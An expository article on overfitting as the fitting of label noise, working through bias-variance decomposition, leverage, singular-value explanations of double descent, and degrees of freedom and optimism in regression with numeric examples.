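# Overfitting as Fitting Noise: How Errors in Training Labels Reach a Model's Predictions

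## Signal, noise and the classical account of overfitting

Overfitting is a common failure of statistical and machine-learning models in which a model matches its training data very closely but predicts new data badly. The standard explanation is that training data contains random errors, such as faulty instrument readings and mislabeled photographs, and a sufficiently flexible model fits these errors along with the real pattern. The errors do not recur in new data, although the pattern does, so the model's predictions go wrong.

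In supervised learning, a training set consists of n examples, each an input x (a patient's test results, the pixels of a picture) with a label y (a blood pressure, the word "cat"). A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its predictions come close to the labels. A loss function penalizes each error. For numerical labels the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and label; for classes the simplest is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Training error is the average loss over the training set. Test error is the average loss on new examples from the same source. Practitioners cannot measure test error exactly, because that would require every example the source could produce, so they estimate it by averaging the loss over examples held out of training. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn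 that confusing this estimate with the true test error can hide noise in the test set and the effects of using the same test data repeatedly.

The classical account starts from a simple picture of a label:

y = f(x) + e

Here f(x) is the signal, the part of the label that the input determines. The other part, e, is label noise, a random error that averages zero, has variance σ² (its average square) and is drawn independently for each example. What counts as noise depends on which inputs the data include. Two houses of the same size can sell for different prices partly because of their location, and if the data omit location, its effect becomes part of e.

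No model can predict e. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, give a short proof that the function of x with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of y at each x, which here is f(x). Even a model equal to f misses each new label by that label's own e, so its test error is σ². This minimum is called the "irreducible error" or "Bayes error". A model's test error minus this minimum is its excess risk, the part that a better model could remove.

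### Ten points, a line and a polynomial

For example, the signal might be the straight line f(x) = 1 + 2x, observed at the ten inputs x = 0, 1, …, 9. Each label is the signal's value plus an independent error of variance σ². We can fit two models to these labels by least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the labels.

One model is a straight line, which has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. There are more independent data points than parameters (n > p), so the problem is overdetermined, and in general no line passes through all ten points.

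The other is a polynomial of degree nine, with ten coefficients. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the general formula. A polynomial of degree K − 1 runs through any K points with different inputs, and its value at any x is a weighted sum of the K labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The degree-nine polynomial therefore fits all ten labels exactly, and its training error is zero. Fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation, and the model size at which it first becomes possible is the interpolation threshold. In linear regression, which includes polynomial fitting because the prediction is linear in the coefficients, the threshold is at p = n. Beyond the threshold, a model can interpolate in infinitely many ways, and its test error may fall again, a pattern called double descent.

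The polynomial has lower training error than the line. Only one polynomial of degree nine or less passes through ten given points, so if all ten label errors were zero, the fitted curve would be the line 1 + 2x. Label noise therefore causes the curve's entire departure from that line, which is why the example suits the classical account so well.

### Bias, variance and the floor

To say how much damage the noise does, imagine repeating the exercise many times with fresh errors. Let g(x) be the prediction of a model after training on one random training set, and m(x) the average of g(x) over all training sets of that size. For a new example at x, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

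E[(y − g(x))²] = (f(x) − m(x))² + E[(g(x) − m(x))²] + σ²

To prove this, we write the miss, y − g(x), as the sum of f(x) − m(x), m(x) − g(x) and e, and square it. The three squares average to the three terms, and the cross terms average to zero because m(x) − g(x) averages to zero by the definition of m, and e averages to zero and is independent of the training set.

The first term, the squared bias, measures how far the average model lies from the signal, and it is large when the model is too rigid to follow f. The second, the variance, measures how widely models from different training sets scatter around their average. The third is the noise variance of the test labels, which no model can reduce. Averaged over new inputs, squared bias plus variance is the excess risk. Theoretical work sometimes adds noise only to the training labels, as *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained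 Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) does, and "test error" then means squared bias plus variance.

In the ten-point example neither model has any bias. The label errors average zero, so both the fitted line and the fitted degree-nine curve equal the true line on average. Any difference in their expected error therefore comes from variance.

| New input | Variance of the line | Variance of the degree-nine polynomial |
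|---|---|---|
| The ten training inputs (average) | 0.20σ² | 1.00σ² |
| x = 4.5, the middle of the range | 0.10σ² | 0.77σ² |
| x = 0.5, between the first two points | 0.29σ² | 37.7σ² |
| x = 10, one step past the last point | 0.47σ² | 184,755σ² |

At the training inputs the polynomial returns the training label, so its variance there equals that of the noise. Geman and colleagues use this case to explain why an interpolating curve is unreliable. The variance is slightly lower in the middle of the range, but the predictions are much worse near the ends. At x = 0.5 a typical prediction misses the true line by about six times the size of a typical label error, and at x = 10 by about 430 times. Hanada's illustration, a degree-five curve through six points scattered around y = x², also strays far from the parabola outside the range of the data.

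When the signal is not a straight line, bias also contributes to the error. An online textbook chapter, *Overfitting*, fits polynomials of degree one to nine to ten points from the curve sin(1 + x²), with noise of standard deviation 0.03. Training error falls with each added degree, from 0.00147 for the line to zero for degree nine. Error on ten new points falls from 0.00215 for the line to 0.00081 for the cubic, then rises to 0.00231 for degree nine. The line is too rigid to follow the curve, while the degree-nine polynomial fits the noise. The cubic's error is below the noise variance of 0.0009, the lowest average error any model could achieve in the long run, but ten test points are a small sample. Across three more training sets, the fits of degree seven to nine vary widely, while those of degree one to three hardly change.

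A model of the same form as the signal can have a much higher test error than a simpler model. Abu-Mostafa's lecture slides on overfitting give an example in which the signal is a degree-ten polynomial with added noise. A degree-ten fit has a training error of 0.034 and a test error of 9.00. A degree-two fit, which cannot represent the signal, has a higher training error, 0.050, but a test error of 0.127. Because the training points are few and noisy, bias adds far less to the test error of the degree-two fit than variance adds to that of the degree-ten fit.

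### Errors in numbers, in classes and in inputs

Additive errors in numerical labels vary in size and sign, so several of them partly cancel. A class label is either right or wrong, and an error can only replace the true class with a wrong one. Geman and colleagues apply the same formula to classes by coding membership of class A as 1 and everything else as 0. The signal f(x) is then the probability that an example with input x belongs to class A, and the noise e is 1 − f(x) for members of A and −f(x) for other examples, with variance f(x)(1 − f(x)). This variance is zero if the input fully determines the class.

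In teaching slides on decision trees (models that sort examples through a series of questions about the input), Moore corrupts the labels of a quarter of the training and test records at random. A tree that ignores the irrelevant inputs errs only on the corrupted quarter of the test records. A tree that keeps splitting on irrelevant inputs until it reproduces every training label errs whenever exactly one of the test record and the training record it copies is corrupted, which happens in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of cases. Right-or-wrong scoring also tolerates some noise that squared error penalizes. If noise lowers a model's estimate for "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still "cat" and only the squared error changes.

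Errors in the inputs are a separate problem. Suppose that in the ten-point example x is misread by a random amount u. The label is then off by e − 2u relative to the recorded input, which looks like extra label noise. But u is also part of the recorded x, so the disturbance is correlated with the input, and the fitted slope shrinks towards zero. In large samples the slope is multiplied by v/(v + s²), where v is the variance of the true inputs and s² that of the misreadings, and collecting more data does not correct this. The classical account leaves this case out. Geman and colleagues also shift inputs at random in one experiment, but they use the shifted position only to determine the class and give the model the unshifted one, so the recorded input is exact and the randomness is in the label.

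Some authors use "noise" more loosely. Hanada applies it to a set of pet photographs that happens to include a few white dogs and no white cats. A model trained on these photographs may learn the false rule that white means dog. Every label is correct, and the false rule comes from the choice of photographs.

### Where the account comes from

Statisticians worked with the tension between bias and variance long before researchers applied it to neural networks. Geman and colleagues credit Ulf Grenander with describing it in 1951 as a kind of "uncertainty principle". They also reprint a 1975 example by Grace Wahba and Svante Wold, in which a smooth curve fitted to 100 noisy points follows the noise or flattens the signal depending on one smoothing parameter. At about the same time as Geman and colleagues wrote, Moody's *The Effective Number of Parameters* related expected test error to expected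 training error for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

Their 1992 paper gave the account its lasting form for neural networks. It treats a network as one more method of estimating f from noisy samples. A network with too few hidden units is biased, and they warn that variance may dominate the error of one with enough units to interpolate the data. A method flexible enough to learn almost anything therefore needs a very large training set, and faster hardware does not change that. They concluded that the networks of their day were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, but they also reported that their results were more complicated for handwritten digits than for artificial data.

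Textbooks have kept the core of this account. Bandeira and colleagues write that overfitting occurs when the model class is too flexible, so that the estimator fits noise in finite samples, and that it shows up as large variance. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, instead describe overfitting as training error near zero while test error stays large. Moore defines overfitting as fitting noise, which makes the noise account true by definition. Abu-Mostafa describes overfitting as training error going down while test error goes up, and calls the fitting of noise the "culprit". This makes the noise account a claim about causes, which evidence could count against.

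### The five premises

1. Each label is signal plus random error. This is the formula y = f(x) + e, with errors that are independent from one example to the next.

2. A flexible model lowers its training error partly by fitting that error. The true line 1 + 2x has an average training error of σ² on the ten points. The fitted line averages 0.8σ², so even two parameters soak up a fifth of the noise, and ten coefficients soak up all of it. Hence the rule of thumb in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025): misses clearly smaller than the measurement uncertainty are a sign that the model is fitting random fluctuations.

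3. The fitted error changes predictions at new inputs. A polynomial cannot bend to meet one wrong label and stay put everywhere else, because every label has a weight in the height of the curve at almost every x.

4. This raises test error, because new errors are independent of old ones. If the same errors came back with the new labels, copying them would pay.

5. Having many more data points than parameters therefore reduces the harm. With least squares, the variance at the training inputs averages σ² times p/n. A hundred points in place of ten would cut it from 0.2σ² to 0.02σ² for the line, and from σ² to 0.1σ² for the degree-nine polynomial, which could then no longer pass through every label.

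## How an error in one label changes a linear model's predictions

Premise 3 is that a fitted label error changes predictions at new inputs. For linear models we can calculate that change exactly. Suppose that in the ten-point example only the label at x = 5 is wrong, by 0.1. At x = 10 the fitted straight line then differs from the true line by 0.013, and the degree-nine polynomial differs from it by 25.2. In both models the difference is the label error times a fixed weight, which is 0.133 for the line and 252 for the polynomial.

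### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

A linear model represents each input as a list of p numbers, its features, then multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds the products. For a straight line, the input 0.1 has the features (1, 0.1), and the parameters are the intercept and the slope. Let x be the feature list of a new input, β the list of parameters, and x·β the sum of their products. Let X be the table with one row of features for each of the n training examples, and Y the list of their labels.

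At the least-squares solution, the derivative of the squared error with respect to each parameter is zero, which gives p equations, XᵀXβ = XᵀY, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. If the training inputs vary in all p directions, which requires n ≥ p, the equations have a single solution:

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

The prediction at the new input is x·β. The labels enter it only through Y, so we can collect whatever multiplies each label into a weight:

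prediction at x = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where wᵢ = x·(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the feature list of training example i. As with the interpolating polynomial, the weights depend only on the inputs. We now replace each label by f(xᵢ) + eᵢ. If the signal is itself linear in the features, the weighted sum of the signal values equals f(x), because least squares recovers a linear signal exactly from error-free labels. Only the errors remain:

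prediction − f(x) = w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

An error eᵢ therefore moves the prediction by wᵢeᵢ, whatever the other labels are. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) uses this formula to measure model complexity. At x = 10 the polynomial's ten weights include −210 and 252, and the squares of all ten add up to the 184,755 in the earlier table.

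Some other methods also predict with weighted sums of labels. The k-nearest-neighbours method averages the labels of the k closest training examples, so each of those labels has weight 1/k, and a wrong label cannot move a prediction by more than its own error. Least-squares weights can be negative, and they can also be far larger than 1, in which case the linear model amplifies the error. Decision trees average the labels within each final group of training examples, but the labels also determine the groups. A wrong label can therefore change the weights too, so the change in the prediction may not be proportional to the error in the label.

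### Leverage

A label's weight in the prediction at its own input is its leverage. If the label rises by 1, the fitted value at that input rises by the leverage. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, proposed leverage as a way to find data points with a strong pull on the fit. For a straight line, the leverage of point i is

1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/S

where x̄ is the average training input and S is the sum of the squared distances of all training inputs from x̄. Points far from the average have the most leverage. In the ten-point example the line has leverage 0.35 at each end and 0.10 near the middle.

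Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all n points add to p, so their average is p/n. When a point has leverage 1, the model fits its label exactly, whatever the label's value. All ten points have leverage 1 under the degree-nine polynomial.

Hoaglin and Welsch suggest examining any point whose leverage exceeds 2p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training points. They apply the rule to ten wooden beams, predicting strength from specific gravity and moisture content. Counting the constant, p is 3, so the limit is 0.6, and one beam has a leverage of 0.604. This beam is both light and dry, while the other light beams are moist, though neither of its measurements is extreme on its own. About 60% of any error in its measured strength would pass into its fitted strength. The fit misses this beam's strength by only 0.17, but would miss it by 0.42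 if the beam were left out of the training data. A small training error at a high-leverage point is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

High leverage does no harm if the label is correct. Hoaglin and Welsch point out that extreme inputs usually carry the most information about the slope, so discarding them can make the estimates much less precise. An alternative is to repeat the measurement, which limits the leverage of each copy. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University include a proof that if r training examples share the same features, each has leverage at most 1/r. A point's leverage h equals the sum of the squared weights in the prediction at its input. Each of the r repeats has weight h in that prediction, so h is at least rh², and therefore at most 1/r. According to the notes, a group of points can still be influential together even if each has low leverage.

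### A line through two nearby points

Leverage is at most 1, but a training label's weight in the prediction at a new input has no upper limit. In this example the signal is again 1 + 2x, with only two training points, at x = 0 and x = 0.1. The correct labels are 1 and 1.2, but the second is recorded as 1.3, an error of 0.1. The line through the two points is 1 + 3x. At x = 1 it predicts 4 instead of 3, an error of 1.0, which is 10 times the error in the label.

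The weights give the same answer. At x = 1, the label at 0 has weight −9 and the label at 0.1 has weight 10. The prediction is −9 × 1 + 10 × 1.3 = 4, of which the label error contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1.0.

If we add a third point at x = 1 with the correct label, 3, the weights for the prediction at x = 1 become −9/182, 10/182 and 181/182, or about −0.049, 0.055 and 0.995. The error of 0.1 now moves that prediction by 0.1 × 10/182, or about 0.0055. The fitted line is roughly 1.049 + 1.956x.

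The number 182 comes from the variances of two estimates of the signal at x = 1. The two-point line's prediction has variance (9² + 10²)σ² = 181σ², and the new label has variance σ². Least squares weights the two estimates in inverse proportion to their variances, so the old prediction gets weight 1/182 and the new label gets 181/182. If the new label were wrong by 0.1, nearly all of that error would appear in the prediction at x = 1, but least squares would no longer multiply it by ten.

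The position of the third point matters far more than having three points. With a correctly labeled third point at x = 0.05, between the other two, the prediction at x = 1 is still wrong by 0.98.

### Separating the error by direction

With two or three points we can see which inputs lie too close together. With many features we need a general measure of how far the training inputs extend in each direction, and the singular value decomposition provides one. It writes the table X as a sum of R pieces, each made of three parts:

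- v_r is a direction in feature space, a list of p numbers with length 1. Different directions are perpendicular.
- s_r is the singular value for that direction. To calculate it, project every training input onto v_r, square the results, add them and take the square root. If s_r is small, the training inputs barely vary along v_r.
- u_r is a list of n numbers with length 1, one for each training example. Its i-th entry is the projection xᵢ·v_r divided by s_r, so it records where each example lies along v_r.

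R is the number of singular values above zero. Each s_r measures the spread of the inputs around zero, or around their average if we subtract the average first.

In these terms, multiplying by (XᵀX)⁻¹ means dividing by s_r² along each direction v_r. The weight wᵢ is therefore the sum over r of (1/s_r²)(x·v_r)(xᵢ·v_r). The last factor equals s_r times the i-th entry of u_r, so one s_r cancels. Multiplying by eᵢ and adding over all training examples gives the formula that Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, use to explain the error peak near p = n:

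prediction − f(x) = sum over r of (1/s_r)(x·v_r)(u_r·E)

E is the list of the n label errors. The product u_r·E is large if the errors rise and fall with the positions of the training examples along v_r, and least squares then fits the errors as if they were a real trend in that direction. It estimates the slope of the trend by dividing by the spread s_r, so the error in the slope is (u_r·E)/s_r. Multiplying this by the new input's position along the direction, x·v_r, gives that direction's part of the error in the prediction.

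The table applies the formula to the prediction at x = 1, before and after the third point.

| Training inputs | Direction | s_r | x·v_r | u_r·E | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | strong | 1.416 | 1.049 | 0.0709 | 0.053 |
| 0 and 0.1 | weak | 0.071 | 0.949 | 0.0705 | 0.947 |
| 0, 0.1 and 1 | strong | 1.868 | 1.320 | 0.0511 | 0.036 |
| 0, 0.1 and 1 | weak | 0.722 | 0.508 | −0.0435 | −0.031 |

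With two points, the weak direction is almost entirely the slope of the line and accounts for about 95% of the error. Its singular value is only 0.071 because the inputs lie 0.1 apart. The third point raises the smallest singular value about tenfold, to 0.722. The two remaining contributions are small and nearly cancel, leaving 0.0055.

### Signal that the training inputs do not reveal

If p exceeds n, many parameter lists fit the training labels exactly, and XᵀX has no inverse. The minimum-norm solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y. Schaeffer and colleagues choose it because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most neural networks, reaches it in linear regression when it starts from zero. Every step adds only multiples of the training inputs, so the parameters are always a combination of those inputs.

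Let β* be the parameters of the true signal. Substituting Y = Xβ* + E into the minimum-norm solution gives the same sum as before plus a new term:

prediction − f(x) = sum over r of (1/s_r)(x·v_r)(u_r·E) + x·(P − I)β*

The matrix P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X keeps the part of a feature list that lies in directions the training inputs cover and removes the rest, while the identity matrix I leaves the list unchanged. The new term is therefore minus the signal in the uncovered directions. It doesn't depend on the label errors, so it would remain even if every label were correct.

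Both terms contribute to the error if we drop the point at x = 0 and keep only the one at x = 0.1, with its wrong label of 1.3. The minimum-norm line is then about 1.287 + 0.129x, which gives 1.416 at x = 1, where the signal is 3. The label error adds 0.109 to the prediction, and the lost signal subtracts 1.693. The label error changes the prediction much less than it did with two points, because the only direction the model fits has a singular value of about 1. Its effect is largest with two points, where p = n, which is a small example of the peak discussed in a later section.

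### What a large error requires

Each contribution to the error is a product, so it is large only if the training inputs barely vary in some direction, the new input lies well along that direction, and the label errors project onto it. In the two-point example, adding a third point at x = 1 removed the weak direction. With only the two original points, the error at x = 0.05 is just 0.05, because that input has almost no component along the weak direction. If both labels are too high by 0.1, the whole line moves up by 0.1, and the prediction at x = 1 is wrong by 0.1. If the first label is too low by 0.1 and the second too high by 0.1, the prediction at x = 1 is wrong by 1.9.

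If the label errors are independent and random, the average value of (u_r·E)² is σ² whatever the direction. Under premise 1, some noise therefore almost always projects onto the weak direction, and the size of the damage depends mainly on the inputs.

*The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) had already connected the error peak to small singular values. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a small singular value is not sufficient to produce the peak. They used three real datasets, on California house prices, diabetes progression and life expectancy in different countries, and one synthetic dataset with labels from a known model. In ordinary linear regression the number of features fixes the number of parameters, p, so they varied the number of training examples, n. Test error peaked sharply at n = p on all four datasets. They then tested their claim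 with three ablations, each of which removed one condition.

- To remove the weak directions, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero, and they tried several cutoffs.
- To keep test inputs out of the weak directions, they projected these inputs onto the directions with the largest singular values.
- To remove the label errors, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every label with that model's prediction. They then trained again on the new labels.

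The 2023 paper reports that each ablation prevented the peak on all four datasets. In a later version, *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues write more cautiously that each one "partially or wholly prevents the divergence". Removing singular values or projecting the test inputs shrank or eliminated the peak, and replacing the labels eliminated it.

The formula follows from algebra, so these experiments could not refute it, but they show that on real data the peak comes from the sum over directions and not from the lost signal. They give less support to the claim that random noise causes the peak. Replacing a real dataset's labels with linear predictions removes measurement errors, but it also removes any real pattern that a linear model cannot represent, and such a pattern could cause the peak even when the labels are correct.

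In *Double descent in quantum kernel methods*, Kempkes, Ijaz and colleagues (2025) extended the derivation to models that encode each input as the state of a quantum computer and then fit a linear function of that state. They repeated the ablations on synthetic data, simulating the quantum computer on ordinary hardware. The peak in test error was more pronounced with lower cutoffs and with test inputs that kept more of their original directions. With label errors removed, test error fell to zero once n reached p. For smaller n, some error remained, as the lost-signal term predicts.

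Removing weak directions is useful for diagnosis but can make predictions worse. In the two-point example, it reduces the label error's contribution at x = 1 from 1.0 to 0.05. But it also removes most of the information about the slope, so the prediction falls from 4 to 1.21, which is much further from the true value of 3. Ridge regression, which Schaeffer and colleagues mention, adds a penalty on large parameters. This reduces the influence of weak directions without removing them entirely, but it also loses some signal.

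### Label errors that training error does not reveal

Someone who can choose the label errors can aim them at the weakest direction, the u_r with the smallest nonzero singular value. The 2024 ICLR Blogposts version of *Double Descent Demystified*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, describes an experiment on linear regression in which the label errors were moved towards this u_r. Test error rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, while training error stayed the same.

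The algebra shows why training error did not change. If n exceeds p, adding a multiple of u_r to the labels changes the fitted values by the same amount, so the differences between labels and fitted values do not change. If n is at most p, the model generally fits every label exactly, and training error is zero with or without the alteration.

For the two-point line, two sets of label errors with the same sum of squares, 0.01, can change the prediction at x = 1 by very different amounts. If both labels are too high by about 0.07, the prediction is wrong by 0.074. If the first label is too low by about 0.07 and the second too high by the same amount, the prediction is wrong by 1.34. The squared prediction error is about 330 times larger in the second case, although the training error is zero in both.

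## Measuring how much noise a model has fitted

Premise 2 is that a flexible model lowers its training error partly by fitting label errors. We know the errors in the ten-point example because we made them. In real data we can't separate the errors from the signal, so we can't tell from a single fit how much of it is noise. But we can ask how strongly a model's fitted values would follow the errors, on average, if the same inputs received new random errors many times. Statisticians call this the model's degrees of freedom.

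Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value at training input i. The definition is

df = [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)] / σ²

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. The inputs are fixed here, so only the error eᵢ in yᵢ varies, and Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) is the average of eᵢ times ŷᵢ. It is zero if the fitted value does not depend on the error and σ² if the fitted value equals the label. Dividing the covariance by σ² gives the share of a label's error that ends up in its own fitted value. In a linear model that share is the label's leverage, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of the leverages.

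Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014), a set of lecture notes, includes the four standard cases.

| Method | Share of each label's error in its own fitted value | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average of all labels | 1/n | 1 |
| Least squares with p parameters | p/n on average | p |
| Average the k nearest labels | 1/k | n/k |
| Copy every training label | 1 | n |

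The straight line in the ten-point example has 2 degrees of freedom, and the degree-nine polynomial has 10. With 100 data points, averaging the five nearest labels has 20 degrees of freedom, the same as a regression with 20 parameters, even though nearest neighbours has no fitted parameters.

### The gap between training error and test error

Degrees of freedom also determine how far training error understates the error on new labels. Suppose each training input receives a fresh label y′ᵢ, with the same signal and a new error. The model's miss on the original label is eᵢ + f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ. Squaring this and averaging gives

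E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = σ² + E[(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)²] − 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance comes from the cross term, because eᵢ averages zero when multiplied by the fixed number f(xᵢ) but not when multiplied by ŷᵢ. For the fresh label the cross term vanishes, as it does in the bias-variance formula:

E[(y′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = σ² + E[(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)²]

Subtracting one line from the other and averaging over the n inputs leaves

expected error on fresh labels = expected training error + 2σ²·df/n

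The statistician Bradley Efron named this gap the optimism of a method. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, prove the formula in the same few steps. The formula holds however the method works, and the errors need not follow a normal distribution.

A least-squares regression with n = 100, p = 20 and noise variance 1, on a signal that is linear in the features, fits the noise in 20 of the 100 directions in which the labels can vary. Its squared training errors therefore sum to 80 on average, which gives a training error of 0.80. The optimism is 2 × 20/100 = 0.40, so the error on fresh labels is 1.20. The true function would have an average error of 1.00 on both. The fitted noise lowers the training error by 0.20 and raises the error on fresh labels by 0.20, which accounts for the factor of 2 in the optimism.

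If the signal also contained a pattern with an average square of 0.3 that the 20 features could not represent, both errors would rise by 0.3, to 1.10 and 1.50. The gap would still be 0.40, because at these inputs bias adds the same amount to the error on old and new labels.

Mallows's Cp, a criterion from 1973 for choosing the size of a regression, applies the formula directly. It adds 2σ²p/n to the training error, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error on fresh labels, and selects the model with the lowest total. In the example, each parameter adds 0.02 to the total, while a useless parameter lowers training error by only 0.01 on average. If only five of the 20 features matter, a regression on those five has an expected training error of 0.95, worse than the 0.80 with all 20, but its Cp averages 1.05 against 1.20. Cp needs only the original fits, whereas cross-validation retrains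 each model on several subsets of the data, but Cp also requires a value for σ². The usual estimate is the sum of squared training errors divided by n − p, which here is 80/80 = 1. Dividing by n would underestimate σ² as 0.80.

### Estimating the covariance by refitting

Most methods have no formula for the covariance, but a computer can estimate it. Carnegie Mellon University's notes recommend fitting the model once, recording its residuals (each label minus its fitted value), and adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values to make new label sets. Refitting the model to each set, perhaps a thousand times, shows how each fitted value varies with its own label. Redrawing whole examples, inputs included, gives a worse estimate because the definition holds the inputs fixed.

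A shortcut for measuring the degrees of freedom is to change the labels slightly and see how much the fitted values change. It works if the errors are normally distributed and the fitted values change smoothly with the labels. Under those conditions, the degrees of freedom equal the expected sum of the derivatives of each fitted value with respect to its own label, a result of Charles Stein's set out in the University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a single altered copy of the labels was enough for deep networks, provided that every training run used the same random starting weights.

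A class label is either 0 or 1, so it can't be changed by a small amount. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip labels instead. They flip a tenth of the labels, retrain the network, and repeat with other labels until each has been flipped once. After 100 such rounds they regress each fitted value on its own label and add up the slopes. They tested the method on small networks with one hidden layer and 200 training examples. They drew the labels at random without regard to the inputs, so anything the networks fitted was noise. The last two columns differ in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

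| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Degrees of freedom, weak decay (0.01) | Degrees of freedom, strong decay (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

A model's parameter count can overstate or understate how much noise it has fitted. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a network with 41 parameters can still produce only four different fitted values. With eight continuous inputs, a network of 21 parameters has 36 degrees of freedom, and one of 101 parameters fits most of the noise in 200 labels. The degrees of freedom can exceed the parameter count probably because a network uses the labels to shape its features as well as to weight them, while least squares uses fixed features.

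Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani (2021), in *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques*, estimate the error directly, without computing degrees of freedom. They add artificial normal noise to the labels to make two copies with independent errors, then train on one copy and test on the other. This gives an unbiased estimate of any method's error on a slightly noisier version of the problem.

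### The cost of searching for a model

Least squares on p features has p degrees of freedom only if the features were chosen without looking at the labels. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, calculates the degrees of freedom when the labels are used to choose the features. In his simplest case there are 100 labels of pure noise with variance 1, and 100 features, each of which is 1 for a single example and 0 for the rest. Best subset selection, which finds the set of features with the best fit after a penalty for each feature, then amounts to keeping every label whose absolute value exceeds a threshold and predicting zero elsewhere. With the threshold at 1, it keeps about 32 features on average but has about 80 degrees of freedom, because the search adds 48 to the 32 fitted parameters. The search favors the labels with the largest errors, which lower training error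 the most when the model fits them.

The optimism formula turns this into errors.

| Model | Training error | Error on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predict zero everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 features chosen in advance | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| About 32 features chosen by search | 0.20 | 1.80 |

An analyst who counted only the 32 kept parameters would calculate a Cp of 0.83 for the searched model and prefer it to the correct answer, which is to predict zero. The same problem arises if the labels determine the number of features. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025), which compares two ways of adding features one at a time, applies the optimism formula at fixed model sizes and cautions that choosing the size from the labels adds degrees of freedom.

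How much extra noise a model fits because of a search for features depends on the data. When ten of the 100 features have effects eight times the size of the noise, a search for a ten-feature model finds the same ten almost every time, and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. In a simulation with 20 examples and ten correlated features, selecting slightly fewer than three features on average used about nine degrees of freedom, nearly as many as fitting all ten. The lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of its parameters, also uses the labels to select features, yet its degrees of freedom equal the average number it selects. This is because it also shrinks the selected parameters towards zero, which reduces the noise fitted by exactly as much as the search increases it.

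Searching for the best features can give a smaller model more degrees of freedom than the full model. Janson and colleagues consider two data points, each with its own feature, so the full model copies both labels and has 2 degrees of freedom. A smaller model may use only one of the features, whichever fits better. Its degrees of freedom can approach 7 for moderate signals, and they have no upper limit. In their simulation with both signal values at 10,000 and a noise variance of 1, the smaller model has about 5,630 degrees of freedom.

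The smaller model keeps the larger label and predicts zero for the other. Since the two signals are equal, which label it keeps depends only on the noise, and a tiny change in one error can make a fitted value jump from 0 to 10,000. The model also always drops the label with the lower error, so the dropped label is on average lower than a fresh one, which makes the training error misleadingly low.

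The formula remains exact in this case, but the degrees of freedom no longer resemble a count of parameters. Noise is also not the main problem here. The optimism is about 11,000, while the total squared error is about 100 million, nearly all of which comes from predicting zero where the signal is 10,000. Janson and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a more ordinary regression with 50 observations and 15 features, where several of the smaller models had more than 15 degrees of freedom. They tried a few random datasets before they found one with a marked effect, so the example proves that this can happen but not how often. They conclude that degrees of freedom and model complexity are different things, and that a larger model need not have more degrees of freedom.

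### Inputs outside the training set

The optimism formula concerns fresh labels at the training inputs. In use, a model mostly receives new inputs, where its weights on the training labels can be much larger. For least squares with a linear signal and normally distributed features, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the optimism at new inputs as σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1)) instead of 2σ²p/n. In the example with n = 100 and p = 20, the expected error is 1.25 at new inputs, compared with 1.20 at the training inputs. With 90 parameters, it is 11.0 compared with 1.90. Cp is therefore a good guide to error at new inputs when n is many times p, and a very poor one when p is close to n.

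Bias does not cancel at new inputs either. In *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, Luo and Zhu (2025) drop the assumption that the signal is linear. If optimism is scaled to equal the number of parameters in the classical case, they find that for large n it equals that number plus a term for the signal the model cannot represent. Suppose the labels are x² plus noise of variance 1, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the model is a line through the origin. Their formula gives 16 for this one-parameter model, and 15 of that comes from the x² signal, which the line cannot represent. This part arises because the fitted slope depends on which inputs were sampled, and it would exist even if every label were exact.

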